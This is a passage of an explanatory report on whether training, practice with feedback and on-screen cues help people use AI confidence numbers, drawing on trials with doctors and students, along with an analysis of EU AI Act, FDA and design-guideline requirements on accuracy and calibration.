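Suppose someone with the average starting values sees a wrong answer marked 80%. They had given it an 83% chance of being right, so the error is −0.83. With the typical rates for the overconfident AI, b drops from 0.60 to 0.22 and w from 0.69 to 0.63. The person would now give another answer marked 80% a 75% chance of being right. A wrong answer marked 50% would change only b, because it gives no evidence of whether answers with higher numbers are more likely to be right.

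After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. People then treated a stated 50% as 13%, but a stated 80% as about 88%. They had learned to dismiss the middling numbers and believe the high ones, which was the right policy for this AI.

The model also shows how some people failed with the reversed numbers. People who succeeded ended with an average w of −2.15, which means they had learned to read the scale backwards. Those who failed ended with a w of about zero, which means they had stopped relying on the number without discovering that it was useful in reverse. Outside a laboratory, ignoring the confidence numbers of such a strange AI would be sensible.

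### Why real users would learn more slowly

The confidence numbers in this experiment were far more informative than those of most language models. The settings that Li and Steyvers published imply an AUROC above 0.99, whereas many of the language models described earlier scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The settings also imply that the overconfident AI was right on only about 1% of the answers it marked 60% but about 95% of those it marked 80%, so people could do well just by finding a cutoff between 60% and 80%.

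Ordinary overconfidence is harder to spot. If a chatbot is right on 80% of the answers it marks 90%, a user would need to check about 70 of those answers to have a good chance of telling it apart from a calibrated chatbot. Few people will ask that many questions on one topic and look up every answer.

Most users also don't get instant feedback. A parent may never find out whether a dose was right, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was. In the skin-image study by Ventura and colleagues, people who never learned the true diagnoses didn't become better calibrated, and it made no clear difference whether the introduction had shown them confident or unconfident example results.

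The AI in the dot experiment behaved the same way throughout, but a developer may update a chatbot to correct its overconfidence after users have learned to allow for it. Someone with the final values above would then treat a calibrated 50% as 13% until they unlearned the habit.

A developer who has tested a system already has hundreds of graded answers, and could turn 50 of them into a practice session with immediate feedback. Users wouldn't have to wait to learn whether each answer was right, but the practice couldn't make weak confidence numbers more informative.

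### Learning how sure to be of oneself

To choose between their own answer and the AI's, users also need to know how reliable their own judgement is. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a type associated with cancer.

Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. In the second phase, they saw an AI's prediction after every judgement. In the final phase, they worked without feedback or AI. The AI was right 94% of the time, and three groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted cell type.

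All three groups began with probabilities that were much too extreme. Only the people who saw the cautious numbers became better calibrated. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.046, and their calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, so the cautious numbers didn't noticeably help people recognize the cells. The people who saw them seem mostly to have learned to be less sure in general.

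People learned different things from feedback and exposure. In the dot experiment, they learned from feedback how far to believe an AI. Here, people were still badly overconfident in themselves after 100 rounds of feedback, which agrees with earlier research that the paper cites. Watching a cautious AI reduced that overconfidence. But the numbers that helped most were miscalibrated and would mislead anyone who used them to decide how far to trust the AI. A developer who wanted both benefits might need one display for training and another for real work.

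### Trained doctors and planted errors

Courses are the usual answer to over-reliance on AI, and the most serious tests of them have involved doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

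The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

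Every doctor in this trial had taken the course, so the result shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

The paper attributes the drop to automation bias, but wrong information may have the same effect whatever its source. A doctor who relied on a textbook with a serious misprint would also do worse, and few people would call that automation bias. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed another group that got the same errors from a colleague or a book. Patients are harmed either way, but the distinction matters for teaching. If doctors check a machine less than they would check a colleague, a course could target that habit. If they check both equally, improving the machine's advice may help more than improving the course.

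An earlier trial has the same gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed a set of cases after AI training. They scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it. Both groups had received the training, so the comparison measures the value of the model, although the paper presents it as a sign that doctors badly need AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it, which suggests that the trained doctors also missed or overruled good advice.

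A lecture on AI's limitations also didn't teach medical students to tell whether a chatbot had influenced them for better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students the lecture and then a case to diagnose, first alone and then with a chatbot. Diagnoses improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. This study also had no comparison group, because every student got the lecture.

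### Lessons compared with no lesson

Trials that compare taught and untaught groups have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave Estonian high-school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or one that also explained how it works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it well. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

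| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Made the right choice overall | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The drop in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because they would then have also rejected more wrong suggestions. But the evidence against that explanation is weak, because students who read the lesson did reject slightly more wrong suggestions, and with only 36 students in the analysis, the true increase could have been as large as 27 points.

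The researchers also left out five students who had read the full lesson in under 30 seconds. That removed people from only one group, so its remaining students may have been more careful than the others to begin with.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments that had better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

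Chiang and Yin's text may have worked because it told people when to be careful. A general call for scepticism doesn't help them choose which answers to doubt. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested such a call in two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over time. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their German research centre, TRR 318, reports that encouraging distrust didn't improve performance and tended to make it worse.

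The best lesson may also depend on who is being taught. *Knowing about knowing* tested a tutorial that helped people judge their own ability more accurately. People who had overestimated themselves tended to rely too little on the AI, and the tutorial corrected this. But it could make reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. A developer who gives everyone the same advice, such as "trust the AI more" or "trust it less", will therefore make some users' reliance worse.

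The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

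Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Their final marks were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

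The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils went to the workshop but missed the test. Still, the changes in behaviour are large, and pupils hadn't practised the science problems in the workshop. Pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and habits didn't predict how they behaved, which is a good reason to judge a course by what people do afterwards instead of by a questionnaire.

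### Cues beside the answer

A cue doesn't require users to remember a lesson. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues with 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The set-up resembled their first trial, with six cases and optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, but this time all the doctors were given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases.

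One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a number and a traffic light. The number was the average confidence of three language models that had assessed the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light would be red if that average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

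Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero but leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain.

The trial had only two groups, so it can't show which cue helped. The rating seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and so gave doctors no way to decide which recommendations to doubt. The benchmark figure may still have made them more careful in general. Outside medicine, benchmark figures may mean little to people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% on a well-known AI benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of how well a model is likely to do.

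The planted errors may have made the ratings look better than they would be in practice. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the recommendations. An error inserted by a researcher is likely to conflict with what these models would have concluded, so they have a good chance of detecting it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, it may well rate that mistake highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The hand-placed warnings in the puzzle-game experiment had a similar advantage over the model's own warnings.

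A cue also differs from a lesson because it may help only while it is present. The doctors had the cues throughout the test, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have examined later recommendations more carefully after the cues were removed.

### What would settle the question?

Practice with feedback has the strongest evidence for changing how people use confidence numbers, at least when the numbers are very informative. The workshop is reasonable evidence that pupils can learn to question an incomplete answer, and the trial of cues suggests that a warning about a particular answer can help doctors who have already had training. None of these studies tested whether people can learn what event a number refers to, that a high number doesn't mean somebody checked the answer, or that small risks add up over a long answer. Those lessons are worth teaching because they are true and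 quick to explain, but they may not change behaviour.

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to take a course, practice on 50 of the AI's past answers with immediate feedback, take an equally long lesson on an unrelated subject, or get no preparation. Half of each group would then see a tested confidence number beside every answer, and the other half would see only the answers. If the course or practice improved decisions more for people who saw the numbers, it would have taught them to use the numbers. An equal improvement in both halves would mean that people had learned something about AI in general.

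Researchers should use errors the AI made itself, and show them about as often as they occur in ordinary use. In the trials with doctors, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong, which may have been enough to make some doctors wary. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each person needs to see about 40 answers to encounter four errors. The researchers should count right answers rejected as well as wrong ones accepted, since a lesson can easily reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

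Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those above. If people varied as much as the Estonian students did, detecting a 10-point change in how often they accept wrong answers would take about 130 people per group, or just over 1,000 for all eight combinations. Participants should take the test again a month later, without further feedback. For the last part of that second test, the researchers could switch to a version of the AI with different calibration, to see whether people notice the change or keep correcting for the old version's faults.

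## What do laws and official guidance require?

As of December 2026, no law or official guidance described here seems to require developers to check that answers marked 85% are right about 85% of the time. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Starting in December 2027 at the earliest, it will require developers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and help people interpret the results. The Act already requires organisations that develop or use AI to teach their staff about it, but it doesn't require them to teach the public.

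### Who has duties under the AI Act, and from when?

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It divides most of its duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the X-ray example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use, so the parent who asks a chatbot about a fever medicine is neither a provider nor a deployer.

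| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy | February 2025 (weaker since July 2026) |
| 13 | Providers must supply instructions with accuracy figures and help with interpreting output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
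| 15 | Providers must achieve and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act cover only high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in July by amending the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

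Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a company starts selling an X-ray program in July 2028, Articles 13 to 15 won't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit how these articles apply to products whose own safety laws give equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which products qualify, so nobody yet knows how much of Articles 13 to 15 will apply to medical devices.

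Most everyday chatbot use isn't high-risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that this leaves advice on health questions largely without an accuracy requirement, though the paper overlooks the medical devices that count as high-risk. Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends partly on the purpose its provider states, including in advertisements. A general chatbot that answers questions about medicines probably isn't a medical device, but one that a company advertises for working out children's doses might be.

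### Who must teach users?

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the European Union's amendment, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones.

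The measures must still take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system, so a hospital should probably do more for radiologists who act on an AI's diagnoses than for office workers who use a chatbot to draft emails. But Article 4 doesn't mention confidence numbers, and the hospital could probably comply by giving staff a general course on AI. The trials in the previous section give little reason to expect that such a course would change how radiologists use a confidence number such as 60%.

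The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it, must adopt recommendations. Either could give more specific advice, such as having people practise on a system's past answers with immediate feedback, which is better supported by evidence than lecturing them.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, will also require deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital would have to decide what training is necessary. This requirement has been postponed too.

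### What must the instructions explain?

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe the data used to train and test it. Where applicable, they must include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

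If the X-ray program displays "60%", that last duty arguably requires the company to explain what the 60% is the chance of. Article 13 doesn't apply yet, so no court can have tested this reading.

Two of the sources of confidence also appear here in rough form. A warning that accuracy falls with a different scanner concerns situational novelty, and a description of the training images gives the hospital some information about familiarity. But this information is in a manual and covers the program as a whole, so a doctor looking at one image couldn't use it to tell whether the program's confidence is low because the cloudy patch is ambiguous or because its training images included few similar cases.

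Also, the provider owes this duty to the deployer, so the instructions go to the hospital rather than the patient. *Recital 74*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, urges providers to communicate the accuracy figures clearly and without misleading statements. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties of their own.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act is unusual in explicitly naming this tendency, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty puts too much weight on providers, doesn't properly address design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and will be hard to enforce.

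The city-photo experiment suggests that awareness alone may not help much either. A provider could meet a duty to make people aware of automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual, and doctors might still accept as many wrong diagnoses as before. To find out whether the paragraph worked, a regulator would have to ask for a trial that counts those errors.

### Does "accuracy" include calibration?

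Article 15 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the system's instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration or confidence in individual answers.

"Accuracy" here means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, which is broader than the share of its answers that are right (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). The provider therefore has to choose suitable metrics, decide how to balance them, measure them on representative data and set a threshold for passing. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most.

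An app might claim to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time, even though it never finds a case. Counting right answers also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

A provider can also report accuracy correctly while its program's confidence numbers are bad. Suppose a program is right on 90% of X-rays but gives every answer 99% confidence. The provider can truthfully declare 90% accuracy, and nothing in Article 15 specifically requires it to add that the 99% is wrong. Under the broader meaning of accuracy, the article could be read more strictly. If the program's task includes telling doctors how likely pneumonia is, a wrong probability is a failure at that task. The provider must also justify its choice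 of metrics in its technical documentation, so an inspector could ask why a program that displays probabilities has no calibration test.

Some researchers want to go beyond overall figures. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) builds on the fact that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. If two X-ray programs each give the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90% of patients but are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree about 20% of patients. Their accuracy figures don't show which ones. Disagreement can therefore identify doubtful individual answers, but it can't show whether a 60% confidence number is calibrated.

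### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to define what "appropriate" means. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised), authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

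The most relevant standard is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let each provider decide what error rate is acceptable. They doubt that any general standard could set this rate, because the acceptable rate depends on the use and on whose risks count most.

That objection is weaker for calibration, because a standard could require any system that displays a probability to report how often answers with that probability were right. The same rule would suit an X-ray program and an exam-marking program, and nobody would first have to agree how accurate either should be. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap between the displayed probability and the actual success rate is tolerable, but hospitals and schools could at least use the published results to judge for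 themselves. The Act's requirement for consistent performance also gives providers a reason to repeat the test after every update, as in the checking protocol described earlier.

### Medical AI in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that performs a medical function. LaRocco and colleagues reviewed its guidance as part of their argument about AI that prescribes medicines. The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices relies on overall accuracy, subgroup results and model cards (short documents that describe a model and its performance). It assumes a human will interpret the output and make the final decision.

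Guidance from January 2026 covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. It clarifies which software counts as a medical device, and it counts autonomous agents as devices. This establishes who regulates these agents, but not how to test their confidence.

According to LaRocco and colleagues, the rules don't require calibrated confidence for each prediction, or a display that separates uncertainty caused by an ambiguous case from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. They contrast "documentation transparency", which covers a model's overall performance at release, with "inferential transparency", which covers each decision as the model makes it. A model card might report 92% accuracy for patients over 65, but it doesn't show how confident the model is about today's patient.

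The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It distinguishes transparency (what happened), explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision). A developer could provide all three and still show 85% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, because explaining how a confidence number was calculated doesn't make it accurate.

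### When the confidence number decides

Calibration matters more when an AI acts alone, because the confidence number may determine whether a human sees the case. Suppose an agent renews prescriptions without a clinician's review whenever its confidence is at least 95%. If the numbers are calibrated, at most about 50 of every 1,000 automatic renewals should be wrong. If renewals with that confidence are right only 85% of the time, about 150 will be wrong.

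H.R. 238, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, subject to official authorization. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its two-year term in January 2027. Utah has gone further with a pilot programme in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Renewals are the least controversial place to start, but only 23.5% of the prescribers in the earlier survey supported AI renewals without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk drugs and uncomplicated patients.

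LaRocco and colleagues object that both proposals allow AI to prescribe before anyone has settled the conditions for doing so safely. They want a calibrated threshold below which the agent must stop, and they cite a finding that four well-known medical models already in use had no way to abstain. They also suggest that the source of uncertainty should affect who is responsible for harm. The clinician who made the final choice would bear more responsibility if several treatments were defensible, and the developer would bear more if the model's training data included too few similar patients.

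This would give developers a reason to find out where their models are weak. But the developer controls the label and would have a financial reason to call a doubtful case ambiguous. Current methods often fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so it would be hard to prove that a label was wrong. A court would have firmer evidence if it asked whether the developer had tested the confidence numbers on patients like the one who was harmed.

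### Voluntary design guidelines

Design guidelines are more detailed than laws. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews international standards and the guidelines of Microsoft, Google and Apple. It recommends that systems communicate their limitations, including when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data, and that developers test the design with a wide range of users. Such tests can reveal a confusing screen but not miscalibrated confidence numbers.

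Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the People + AI Guidebook, advises developers to test whether showing confidence helps users, and to leave it out if it doesn't affect decisions or could mislead people. It describes percentages as risky because users need to understand probability to interpret them. A user may not know, for example, what to do differently at 85.8% than at 87%. The chapter advises developers who use categories such as "high" and "low" instead to make clear what action each one calls for.

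The chapter also has good advice on sources of confidence. In one example, a running app warns users after 6pm that its route recommendations don't account for street lighting. The chapter prefers this to a plain "be careful" because runners learn what information is missing and can check it themselves. Another example is a plant-identification app whose training data is 75% North American and 25% South American. Telling users this could help them decide how far to trust the app where they are.

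When confidence is low, the chapter suggests listing several possible answers. It doesn't distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones, although many of the prescribers in the survey did.

It also doesn't recommend that developers check calibration, though two of its examples show why they should. One display reads "Poison oak (80%)", with no indication of what the 80% refers to or whether anyone has tested it. Another is a message that an app categorizes images "with 80% confidence on average", but average confidence can be far from accuracy, as it was for DeepSeek in the author-identification study.

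Google PAIR suggests testing a confidence display by asking people how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. But someone who mistakenly thinks 80% means the answer has already been checked might rate both highly. A developer would learn more by asking people what they think the 80% means and watching what they do when the answer is wrong.
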